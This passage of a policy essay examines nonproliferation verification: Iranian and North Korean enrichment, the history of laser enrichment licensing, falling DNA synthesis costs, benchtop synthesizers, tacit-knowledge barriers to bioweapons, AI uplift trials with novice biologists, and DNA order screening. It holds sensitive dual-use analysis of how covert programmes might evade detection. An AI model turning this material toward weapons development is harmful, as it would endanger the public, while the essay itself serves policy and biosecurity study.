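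The attacks help explain why inspectors lost track of the stock, since the inspectors were still checking it when the bombing began. They cannot explain the undeclared work at the four older locations or Iran's decision in 2021 to stop applying the Additional Protocol. The four Western governments that drafted the September resolution argue that the attacks don't explain Iran's continuing refusal of access either. Their statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), acknowledges that safety concerns disrupted inspections but maintains that no technical obstacle remains. In November the agency was still urging Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

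The bombing of Natanz and Fordow removed much of what inspectors knew how to watch. They had known where the plants were and roughly what each produced. Now they have to account for uranium that Iran may have moved and for centrifuges they have not counted since 2021.

### What satellites show of North Korea

North Korea has admitted no IAEA inspectors since 2009, and the agency now follows its programme mainly through satellite images. Even so, Grossi could tell the board in November 2026 that North Korea was operating enrichment plants at Kangson and Yongbyon and building another at Yongbyon, as AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) reports. He also described a new extension to the original Yongbyon plant. Work on it was under way by mid-September, and the outside was complete by late October.

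*UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026) reports that Grossi's statement confirmed what the specialist news service NK Pro had already published about the extension in September. Commercial satellites have given private analysts a view of other countries' building work that only a few governments had during the Cold War.

An image of a roof doesn't show how many centrifuges are under it or how well they run. Outsiders depend heavily on what North Korea chooses to reveal about the inside of these plants, as it did when it invited Hecker in 2010. The world has known about Yongbyon's enrichment plant for sixteen years, yet North Korea has kept expanding it. Timely detection deters only if somebody acts on the discovery, and the governments that wanted to stop North Korea had few options left because it had already tested a plutonium weapon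 in 2006.

### Kemp's argument for addressing motives

Kemp thinks that looking for hidden plants tackles the problem too late. For his 2014 article, he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He found that today's nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past programmes. He concludes that denying governments technology can only delay them, and that policy has to address why they want nuclear weapons.

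Some countries want nuclear weapons because they feel threatened, and Kemp told MIT News that other countries should work to reduce those threats. Some want the weapons for status, which he considers a harder problem. He proposed building a norm that would make leaders ashamed to seek nuclear weapons, and cited chemical weapons as a precedent. The few dictators who had built chemical weapons were shunned abroad and eventually lost power. This precedent is suggestive at best, since those governments had many other enemies and problems.

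Kemp's evidence on restraint is stronger. Most of the countries that developed centrifuges by themselves, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp argues that they valued their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than a weapon they had no urgent need for. He expected trouble from states with few such ties to lose, such as North Korea and Iran.

Kemp concedes, somewhat at odds with his conclusion, that restricting access to equipment can add to the difficulties of states that manage research badly, such as Libya. Controls may therefore still stop some badly run governments from getting nuclear weapons, even if they barely slow competent ones. This matters more than the small number of cases suggests, because a badly run government with nuclear weapons is a frightening prospect.

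### Why so few countries have built the bomb

Other scholars doubt that cheaper technology changes much. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, has asked why so few countries have nuclear weapons when the number able to build a bomb keeps growing. Kenneth Waltz, who thought the spread of nuclear weapons might be a good thing, called its pace "glacial". Montgomery builds on both and argues that new technology usually has little net effect on proliferation. After gaining access to a technology, a country must still get it working and fit it into a larger weapons programme, while other governments try to stop it.

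Montgomery's main example is the Khan network, which he concludes slowed the spread of nuclear weapons on balance, though it looks at first like the clearest case of technology spreading out of control. The stolen plans were for a design that Urenco had already abandoned. They were incomplete and partly wrong, and they came without the tacit knowledge of the people who drew them up. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to follow them. Citing Kemp, Montgomery notes that Pakistan's design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for the simpler machines that other countries developed themselves. Iran and Libya inherited the same difficult design, and the parts they ordered helped foreign intelligence services track and sabotage their work.

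It is a persuasive account of Khan's customers, but it is less reassuring about other countries. If countries that developed their own simpler centrifuges took a third as long, the best-known failures may be due to an unusually bad method. A government that avoids foreign suppliers also leaves intelligence services fewer purchases to track. North Korea still needed some imports, but it chose a better design than Iran or Libya did and probably began making the parts itself by 2009, so on this point Montgomery's evidence supports Kemp.

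Their disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Montgomery also thinks that many countries stopped for lack of a strong reason to continue. He lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among those that only explored the possibility of a weapon, while Brazil and Argentina went somewhat further. He also thinks that highly personal dictatorships seem to seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they govern badly. He cites Hymans's research on how governments manage their scientists as part of the evidence. So the states that most wanted a bomb have often been among the worst at building one. This has been lucky, and centrifuge technology doesn't guarantee that it will continue.

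The slow spread of weapons is therefore weak evidence that verification works. Sweden and Switzerland gave up pursuing a bomb for reasons other than being caught by inspectors, and Libya's programme was failing before anyone intercepted its parts. North Korea is evidence against verification. Iran is better evidence for it, because outsiders exposed both Natanz and Fordow before they could produce anything, and inspectors then tracked the uranium closely until the war.

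But restraint may depend partly on inspection. Governments that don't want a bomb still have to worry about their neighbours, and accepting inspectors is one way they can reassure each other. Writing about 3-D printing, Montgomery similarly suggests that a state can show its purposes are civilian by accepting intrusive monitoring. The number of nuclear-armed states doesn't show which governments never wanted a weapon and which would have wanted one without this reassurance.

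Kemp's remedy would also need inspectors. A settlement that gave Iran less reason to want a bomb would probably limit enrichment, and the other parties would want to check that Iran was complying. In a June 2026 statement, Grossi backed negotiations towards such a settlement and warned that an agreement without verification by the agency would not withstand scrutiny (IAEA, 2026). His inspectors would first have to find the 440.9 kilograms.

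## Laser enrichment, a reduction long forecast

Lasers may shrink uranium enrichment plants further than gas centrifuges have. Since the 1970s, physicists have expected plants that separate isotopes with lasers to be smaller than centrifuge plants and use less electricity. But no company has built a commercial laser plant, and centrifuges still do all the world's commercial enrichment. The predictions go back about fifty years, long enough to check how good they were.

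### From the first forecasts to the 2026 licence

Some of the first people to work on laser enrichment worried that it would be too easy. Arthur Kantrowitz founded the Avco-Everett Research Laboratory, where two researchers developed an early method. A history from Optica, a scientific society, quotes his first reaction: "A garage operation for separating uranium isotopes is a frightening thing."

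Laser enrichment proved far too hard to do in a garage. The American programme ran for 27 years and cost more than $2 billion, according to *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* by James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a company the government had created to lead domestic enrichment, abandoned the programme in 1999. In a 2010 NPR story that GENI reposted, the physicist Francis Slakey said that more than a dozen countries had tried laser enrichment and most had given up. According to a press article quoted in Law in Action's *Lasers for Nuclear Weapons*, they gave up largely because they could make only tiny batches.

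The one process that survived was SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation), which the Australian company Silex Systems developed in 1992, according to Innovation Toronto. USEC paid for some of the early research, and in 1999 the American government approved the technology's transfer from Australia. Two years later it classified SILEX. This was the first time it had used its powers over nuclear secrets to classify information that belonged entirely to a private company, according to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* USEC withdrew in 2003 because it thought SILEX too expensive to commercialize, and turned to centrifuges.

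General Electric acquired the rights to SILEX in 2006 and merged its nuclear business with Hitachi's the next year. The merged company, GE Hitachi, developed the technology through a venture called Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), which the Canadian uranium company Cameco also joined. In 2010 the partners hoped to build an industrial-scale pilot plant in 2012, according to *Laser Uranium Enrichment Makes a Comeback* (2010), an article reposted on Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire. Physics Today's *Laser uranium enrichment provokes nuclear bomb fears* (2011) reported that by August 2011 General Electric had finished two years of tests and was seeking permission for a $1 billion plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, approved a plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, on 25 September 2012.

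GE Hitachi never built the laser enrichment plant. An NRC spokesman expected the company to decide by the end of 2013, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Grants License for Laser-Powered Uranium Enrichment*. The National Interest reported around then that construction was under way, but in March 2016 Acton was still waiting for a decision. *SILEX*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites low uranium prices as the reason the plant was not built. GE Hitachi gave up its majority stake in Global Laser Enrichment, and NRC records show that the licence ended in January 2021.

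Silex Systems now owns most of GLE, and Cameco owns the rest. GLE kept its test equipment running in Wilmington and gradually scaled it up from a laboratory bench to an industrial-sized separator, according to the NRC. The Department of Energy also gave GLE a new line of business, recovering usable uranium from a stockpile of depleted uranium at Paducah, Kentucky. The company applied for a licence to build a plant there in June 2025 and announced in September that it had completed a large-scale demonstration. The NRC granted the licence on 30 November 2026 after a 16-month review (World Nuclear News, *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant*, 2026).

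The project would cost $1.76 billion and could supply 47 percent of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought in 2025 (Mercer, 2026, *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*). GLE aims to start production in 2030 but has not made a final decision to invest. GE Hitachi was in much the same position in 2012, with a licence and no commitment to build. GLE's prospects look better because it has completed a successful demonstration, signed a long-term sales agreement with Cameco and begun preparing the site.

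### Whether a working plant would help others

Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen argued against SILEX in *Nature* in March 2010. They warned that enrichment was becoming so cheap and compact that satellites would be virtually unable to detect it. They also thought the public had little to gain. Enrichment is only about 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, and they estimated that even on generous assumptions SILEX would save the average American consumer less than two dollars a month.

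Other critics worried about what other countries would learn from a successful plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will lasers brighten nuclear's future?* (2008) reported warnings that even a sign of success from Wilmington could start a global push to develop similar technology. Kemp, the centrifuge historian, expected sensitive information to leak and more states to take an interest, according to Ploughshares' *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation* (2012). Charles Ferguson of the Federation of American Scientists thought the most important secret, that laser enrichment is practical, was already out.

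The argument has a good precedent, since after 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible. But the success may not need to be commercial. Iraq, South Korea and Iran all worked secretly on laser enrichment without a profitable plant to imitate, and a government that wants a bomb can accept a process that loses money. One person who wrote to the NRC argued that the risk depends on whether a process works at all, and another that even an inefficient pilot plant could be dangerous.

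If so, the critics were right about the danger but may have overestimated how much withholding the licence could do to prevent it. GLE's test equipment had already given other countries reason to think lasers could work. A commercial plant would give them more reason, because most of the earlier programmes stopped when they could not scale up, and a plant serving customers would prove that scaling up was possible.

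GE Hitachi replied that the process was too difficult to copy. The company's unpublished risk assessment described this difficulty as the greatest barrier to the technology's spread, because lasers are much harder to master than centrifuges. This is a good argument for now. If Kemp is right that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge, a government in a hurry has little reason to choose lasers. But centrifuges were also too difficult for most countries until ordinary manufacturing improved enough to make them. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2026, says a secret laser programme would still need rare expertise and powerful lasers that many states would struggle to get. It nevertheless forecasts that the technology will make things easier for a determined government.

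Defenders also trusted secrecy, since the government had classified the process. Export-control specialists praised GE's record of following the rules. Robert Shaw of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies added that much of the equipment might be custom-made, in which case an order would alert the supplier. NTI is less hopeful, since laboratories, factories and hospitals buy specialized lasers for ordinary reasons.

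Refusing the licence might only have moved the work abroad. Silex Systems is Australian, and Acton asked whether the United States could have stopped it from taking the technology to another country. He didn't think the right decision was obvious, but he criticized the government for never having tried to weigh the benefits against the risks.

### How much smaller a laser plant would be

The NRC did not accept that laser plants would be hard to find. In its *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), the agency wrote that the Wilmington plant would need nearly 100 acres, with a main building that covered about 600,000 square feet and was 160 feet high in parts. The agency expected the plant to be only a third to a half smaller than a comparable centrifuge plant and to use a similar amount of energy, although GE Hitachi had advertised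 lower energy use as an advantage. The Paducah site is larger, at 322 acres, according to the NRC.

These figures describe plants that would supply many power reactors, whereas the critics feared a small secret plant that would supply a weapon or two. NTI cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant able to supply at least one weapon a year could be smaller than a basketball court, in which case a search for 100-acre sites would miss it.

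Yet the same estimate also weakens the critics' case. Kemp's centrifuge plant, with a similar purpose, would fit in a high-school cafeteria. Both sizes are rough, but the reduction from a cafeteria to a basketball court is tiny compared with the reduction from Oak Ridge's 44 acres to a cafeteria. Inspectors already struggle to detect small centrifuge plants by their size or power use, so a laser plant would make their work harder mainly in other ways, for instance by using equipment they have not learned to look for.

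### The request for a proliferation assessment

In April 2010 the NRC's chairman said that SILEX deserved a closer look. GE Hitachi objected that the agency had never considered proliferation risks before and should not start now, according to *NRC chairman says SILEX needs a careful look* (2010). By that summer the NRC was standing by a decision not to do an assessment, as the disarmament campaigners Weiss and Burroughs (2010) complained in a letter to the State Department.

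In November 2010 the American Physical Society (APS), where Slakey worked on public affairs, petitioned the NRC to require every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing licence to assess the proliferation risks of its plant. (Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.) The NRC received 2,389 responses, mostly identical emails in favour, and two letters against. It licensed the Wilmington plant before ruling on the petition. A month later its staff recommended denying the petition, and the commissioners agreed in May 2013.

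The NRC gave several reasons. It said that a company's assessment would have little value because companies have no access to secret intelligence, and that existing rules already required licence holders to protect classified information and account for their uranium. It also said that wider questions about the spread of nuclear weapons belonged to the president, Congress and the State Department. The agency declined to consider whether granting a licence would show other countries that a technology works, or whether refusing one would send the technology abroad.

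The NRC's first reason was fair. GE Hitachi's assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies, which suggests that the APS was wrong to ask companies to do this work. But the NRC had less justification for leaving the wider questions to others. Acton found that the executive branch had ignored the matter. The government's only formal assessment, in 1999, covered the transfer of SILEX from Australia and did not consider what might follow if the technology succeeded commercially. He also cites a 2012 Congressional Research Service finding that the NRC could reasonably have concluded it had the authority to require assessments.

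Slakey and Cohen had a further motive. They wrote in *Nature* that they expected a review of proliferation risks to discourage commercial research on enrichment, so a defender of SILEX could reasonably suspect that the request for more information was partly an attempt to stop the project.

The commissioners told their staff to check periodically that the rules could handle new enrichment technologies (Bavol 2013, *Staff Requirements*). After GLE's 2025 demonstration, CSIS was still calling for a comprehensive public assessment and complained that much of the debate relied on outdated studies of earlier laser processes.

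### A poor record of forecasts

Laser enrichment shows that people can forecast a smaller footprint for decades before anyone makes the process practical. In 2010 the companies expected the first industrial-scale plant in two years. At the end of 2026 the first commercial plant is still about four years away, and that date depends on an investment decision GLE hasn't made.

Outside experts also expected events to move faster than they did. Kemp warned in July 2012 that the Wilmington licence would be a "watershed moment" for the spread of nuclear weapons, but the licence ended without a plant being built. The critics were mostly predicting what would happen after a commercial success, which has not occurred, so their prediction that other countries would follow is still untested.

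Secrecy was partly to blame for the wrong forecasts. Acton said in 2012 that nobody without access to GE Hitachi's private information could know whether the process would be profitable. Classification may slow the spread of a technology, but it also makes the technology's arrival harder for outsiders to predict. Even the companies, which had the information, guessed wrong, because they had to predict the uranium market as well as their own engineering.

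Experts have also been too pessimistic about enrichment technology, as Kaiblinger's German colleague was when he dismissed the centrifuge, so adding twenty years to every such forecast would not be a reliable correction.

The long delay is also only partly reassuring. USEC and GE Hitachi stopped for commercial reasons, and a government that wants a bomb doesn't have to compete with centrifuges on price. The failure of so many national programmes suggests the engineering was hard too, but it doesn't rule out a secret plant before GLE's commercial one. The IAEA has acknowledged that its experience with laser enrichment is "very limited", because it had no operating declared laser plant to inspect.

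## DNA synthesis from specialist laboratories to benchtop machines

DNA synthesis became cheap quickly, unlike laser enrichment, which stayed expensive for decades after experts expected it to become cheap. A gene 1,000 bases long (bases are the four chemical units that make up a DNA sequence) cost about $4,000 to order in 2003 and about $20 in 2017.

DNA synthesis never required a large facility like K-25. A room where people make DNA looks much like any other biology laboratory, so Charles Reeves would have had nothing to measure. More people can now afford synthetic DNA, but there is disagreement about how much closer this brings an untrained person to a biological weapon.

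### Why most laboratories order their DNA

A living cell can only copy DNA it already has, but a scientist who knows a sequence can synthesize it without a sample. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop medicines, crops and fuels.

A synthesis machine adds one base at a time to a growing strand, and occasionally an addition fails. If each addition works 99 percent of the time, about 37 percent of strands 100 bases long are correct, compared with only 13 percent of strands 200 bases long. Machines therefore make short single strands, called oligonucleotides. To produce a gene, somebody has to join many of these strands into a longer double-stranded piece and check it for errors.

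This extra work used to make up most of a gene's price. Carlson (2007), in *Updated, um, Carlson Curve for DNA Synthesis Productivity*, reported that a finished gene cost about ten times as much per base as short strands. Companies kept their costs secret, so he had to guess that assembly cost five to eight times as much as the strands.

Small chemical synthesizers have been on sale since the 1980s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. But the traditional chemistry uses hazardous ingredients, and few laboratories need enough DNA to keep a machine busy. A company with thousands of customers can run its machines all day and employ specialists to look after the equipment. EBRC's research roadmap, *Engineering Biology*, describes suppliers competing on price, accuracy, speed, confidentiality and customer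 service. Customers order online, and short strands usually arrive within days, while genes take from about a week to several weeks.

DNA synthesis became cheaper while most laboratories left it to a limited number of companies. Those companies can see what their customers order, so governments can look there for dangerous requests.

### Prices of short strands and whole genes

Carlson (2022) began collecting DNA prices in 2000, mostly by telephoning people who did the work. His published table runs to 2017. It gives these prices per base, from which the last column follows:

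| Year | Short strands | Whole genes | Gene price divided by strand price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $0.15 | $4.00 | 27 |
| 2006 | $0.10 | $1.00 | 10 |
| 2009 | $0.08 | $0.39 | 4.9 |
| 2012 | $0.06 | $0.20 | 3.3 |
| 2014 | $0.06 | $0.15 | 2.5 |
| 2016 | $0.05 | $0.03 | 0.6 |
| 2017 | $0.05 | $0.02 | 0.4 |

The earliest prices were higher still, at $0.75 per base for short strands in 1995 and $25 per base for genes in 1999. From those dates to 2017, the price of genes halved about every 21 months, while the price of short strands took more than five years to halve.

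By 2016, a base in a finished gene cost less than a base in a short strand, even though companies make genes out of short strands. The table gives the price of strands grown in columns, which yield enough of each sequence to sell separately. Carlson's later update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, explains that gene makers can now use strands grown on arrays, which produce very small amounts. Array strands reportedly cost between a thousandth and a tenth of a cent per base, although Carlson finds these prices hard to determine.

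Gene prices fell by a quarter between 2012 and 2014, then to a fifth of their 2014 level by 2016. The switch to arrays may explain the second drop, since a new process would lower prices suddenly, but the table doesn't show which method each company used.

The price of DNA may also differ from the cost of making it. Carlson says companies have often sold DNA at a loss, some to attract customers for other services, and that many went bankrupt. Most of the companies that once sold synthesis no longer exist. He expects prices could sometimes rise as competitors disappear or stop accepting losses.

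Customers need very little of the product, which is part of the difficulty. Once a scientist has one correct copy of a sequence, living cells can make as many more as the work requires. Synthetic DNA is somewhat like a file of model weights in this respect, although cells take more work to maintain than a hard drive.

### Milestones in the policy debate

In 2002 virologists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made poliovirus from commercially available materials, after about three years of work. According to Kathleen Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013), the work's publication led officials to worry that terrorists could obtain what they needed just as easily.

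The J. Craig Venter Institute published a synthetic copy of a small bacterium's genome in 2008. Vogel reports that this took ten researchers several years, with help from three gene synthesis companies. In 2010 the institute put a larger synthetic genome into a cell, which lived and reproduced. The effort reportedly cost about $40 million. President Obama asked his bioethics commission to review the field, and it recommended continued monitoring without new restrictions.

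A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta published its synthesis of horsepox in 2018. The work took roughly half a year and reportedly cost about $100,000. Horsepox is not considered a serious danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Critics objected that publishing the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Evans's team hoped the synthesis would lead to a safer vaccine.

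The drop from $40 million to $100,000 in eight years partly reflects differences between the two projects. A bacterium's genome is usually much longer than a virus's, and the Venter Institute was also paying for years of unsuccessful attempts. Evans's group already specialized in this family of viruses, and the $100,000 doesn't include the cost of acquiring that experience.

### What benchtop machines can do

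A *benchtop synthesizer* makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so the user doesn't have to order it from a company. According to NTI (2023), the machines have improved because laboratory automation has advanced and because some newer models build DNA with enzymes, which are easier to use than the traditional chemistry and need less hazardous ingredients.

The Arms Control Association reports that the enzymatic machines can make pieces up to 120 bases long, compared with 50 for earlier chemical ones, and expects the limit to keep rising. Many genes are more than 1,000 bases long, so a user who wants one still has to join pieces and check the result. NTI identifies accuracy and the automated assembly of long pieces as the machines' main limits.

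NTI thinks customers will value the machines' speed and privacy most. A company working on a new drug may not want a supplier to see its sequences, but someone with a dangerous sequence would value privacy too. Sarah Carter, a policy consultant who worked on NTI's study of the machines, warns that they could disrupt a market in which customers order from a select set of providers. Bostrom's proposal to leave synthesis to a few monitored companies would be much harder to carry out if thousands of laboratories already owned a machine.

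It is unclear how many laboratories will buy a benchtop machine. These machines compete with companies that have often sold DNA below cost, which Carlson says makes it hard to sell machines at all. In his 2025 update, he says nobody has released a new synthesis instrument since 2008. This is too strong if it includes benchtop models, since IFP, a Washington think tank, says some have recently come to market. Manufacturers seem to publish little that would let outsiders compare the machines' performance.

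### Whether cheaper DNA makes a weapon easier

IFP says that thousands of people can already make a living virus from synthetic DNA, and expects the number to grow. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has warned for years that this kind of access could let individuals cause a pandemic. SecureBio, a nonprofit he co-founded, argues that too many experts treat laboratory inexperience as a reliable defence.

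The dispute is largely about tacit knowledge. Vogel uses the poliovirus experiment to show how much it matters. Buying the materials was fairly easy, but the Stony Brook team succeeded only after learning to judge by sight and other senses when one ingredient was ready. Other people failed even with the written instructions and free access to the materials. According to Vogel, even specialists in the virus have found the skill difficult to acquire.

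She also describes a London workshop in 2012 that compared two ways of forecasting biotechnology. One assumed that its power and availability would grow steadily as information and equipment spread. The other drew on case studies lasting 20 to 30 years, which showed slow and irregular progress. New biotechnologies had typically taken 35 years to become useful, even for companies with plenty of money. Vogel prefers the second approach. It fits the history of commercial products well, but attackers, unlike companies, don't have to satisfy regulators or make a profit.

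Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has studied the weapons programmes themselves. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that the main barrier to biological weapons is knowledge, and that analysts wrongly apply lessons from nuclear weapons, which depend on materials that are hard to get. Biological equipment has many peaceful uses and is widely sold, so she says analysts who see materials as the main barrier conclude that biological weapons must be easy to make.

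She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. The Americans said they had needed about two decades to understand their organisms well enough to use them as weapons. A Soviet institute staffed by leading virologists took about five years to learn the work, even with training from experienced weapons scientists. One Russian scientist told her that a terrorist group could easily make such a weapon, but he had changed his mind by the end of the conversation, after she asked him to describe each stage.

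Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how Soviet officials moved production of an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that designed it to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant received detailed instructions and samples but could not make the weapon until the designers came to work alongside its staff. Adapting the process to local conditions took three more years, for a total of five, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

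She concludes that some knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, so nobody can write it all down. A secret programme also has to restrict who talks to whom, which makes learning harder. Hiding a programme may therefore make it less likely to succeed, even if nobody is close to finding it.

This is strong evidence against the idea that anyone with cheap DNA and instructions could build a military weapon, but weaker evidence that an individual could not cause harm. The Soviet and American governments wanted weapons they could produce in quantity and rely on in war, while someone who only wants to cause harm might settle for much less. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that terrorist groups have usually failed completely. But those groups had far less help than is available now, and there are few cases to learn from.

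In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute how hard the relevant skills are to learn. They object to using “tacit knowledge” for everything from handling liquids accurately to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or weeks alone, but that solving unfamiliar problems takes years of experience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

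They accept that expert judgment is a barrier but argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require it. The disagreement is mainly about this claim. The number of biology graduates shows that many people can learn routine work, usually with help from teachers and colleagues, but not what someone with routine skills could do alone and in secret.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also warn that trusting tacit knowledge to be a barrier could create a false sense of security. Their example is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemical work to build a bomb, which shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical skills. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's central point is that living organisms are much less predictable than chemicals.

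### Trials of AI help for beginners

If written instructions aren't enough, an AI model that answers questions and comments on mistakes might provide some of what is missing. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems. That summer, the research group Active Site tested whether such knowledge would help beginners in a real laboratory.

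In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked independently on harmless tasks that imitated parts of the process of making a virus. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the biology. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

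Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

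These results can support either side of the argument about tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But 55 percent of those without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor.

AI was much more useful for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 beginners on written questions and programming tasks in biology. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Together with the laboratory trial, this seemed to support Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, since help with written knowledge hadn't led to success in the laboratory.

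A reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND has weakened that interpretation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read participants' conversations with the AI models and checked their laboratory notebooks. On one of the core tasks, many participants had failed at a planning step that needed only a computer, often because the AI had given them wrong advice. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had started the practical work with a correct plan. The reanalysis found only 29, of whom 12 succeeded, which raises the success rate from 21 to 41 percent.

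Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with the wrong plan might have failed at the practical work anyway. Those who planned correctly may also have been the most capable participants. Even so, bad advice clearly caused some of the failures that others had attributed to lack of practice.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued that beginners would be unable to recognize an AI model's mistakes, and the transcripts support her. But beginners don't need to recognize mistakes that better models can avoid, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important ones. In an article written after July 2025, Vogel called the possibility that AI would contribute to biological weapons "distant". That is harder to accept now that models give better advice than they did in the trial, although people with good advice can still fail in the laboratory.

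The trial also left out much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers difficult. Participants did not have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials, or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which someone starting alone would have to do. The researchers therefore caution against concluding that their successful participants could have set up a laboratory or finished a whole project. They also warn against treating the weak effect of 2025 models as the most that AI could do.

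In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial with a larger effect, in which AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

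## Screening DNA orders when synthesis leaves the companies

A person who wants to misuse synthetic DNA first has to get some, which has usually meant ordering it. Carter wrote in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* that nearly all synthetic DNA came from centralized providers that screened their customers.

DNA companies receive the exact sequence and the customer's name, which is far more than an analyst looking for a hidden plant can see. Reeves, for example, could only infer uranium output from electricity. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls synthesis a critical point of control because it turns a digital design into physical material.

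### How a company screens an order

*Synthesis screening* means checking customers and checking DNA orders for *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The US health department's guidance, outlined in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, asks companies to do both checks and keep records.

A DNA synthesis company confirms who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to want the DNA. Software compares the sequence with a database of sequences of concern. People who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests also order such sequences, so a match doesn't prove bad intent. A trained person reviews doubtful cases and may ask about the customer's work. The company then fills the order, refuses it or reports it. Its records let investigators trace the DNA if something goes wrong.

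Human review is the expensive part of screening. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Staff would have to review about 1,000 harmless orders to catch the malicious one. Software that flagged fewer orders would save work but might miss it.

The software also has to keep up with advances in biology. Researchers found a gap in screening involving AI-designed proteins, reported it and helped repair it. Horvitz (2026) has since tested the patched tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*.

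Many American companies screen DNA orders even though no law requires it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost modest but says that some companies skip screening to save money, which puts competitors that screen at a disadvantage. RAND says that the company pays for screening while society as a whole gets the benefit. Even a company that believes in screening therefore has a reason to do less of it than the public would want.

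This helps explain why parts of the industry have asked for regulation. In June 2026 an open letter called on the US Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included leaders of American DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

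### The American rules

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American policy from voluntary guidance in 2010, which companies turned into industry standards, to a revised version in 2023. In April 2024, the Biden administration published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), written by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Under the framework, researchers with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers that followed its rules, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains.

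Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gives the framework's starting date as 26 April 2025. Nine days later, on 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to revise or replace it. The agencies missed the order's deadline by 15 months, and in the meantime suppliers didn't know what the government would require of them.

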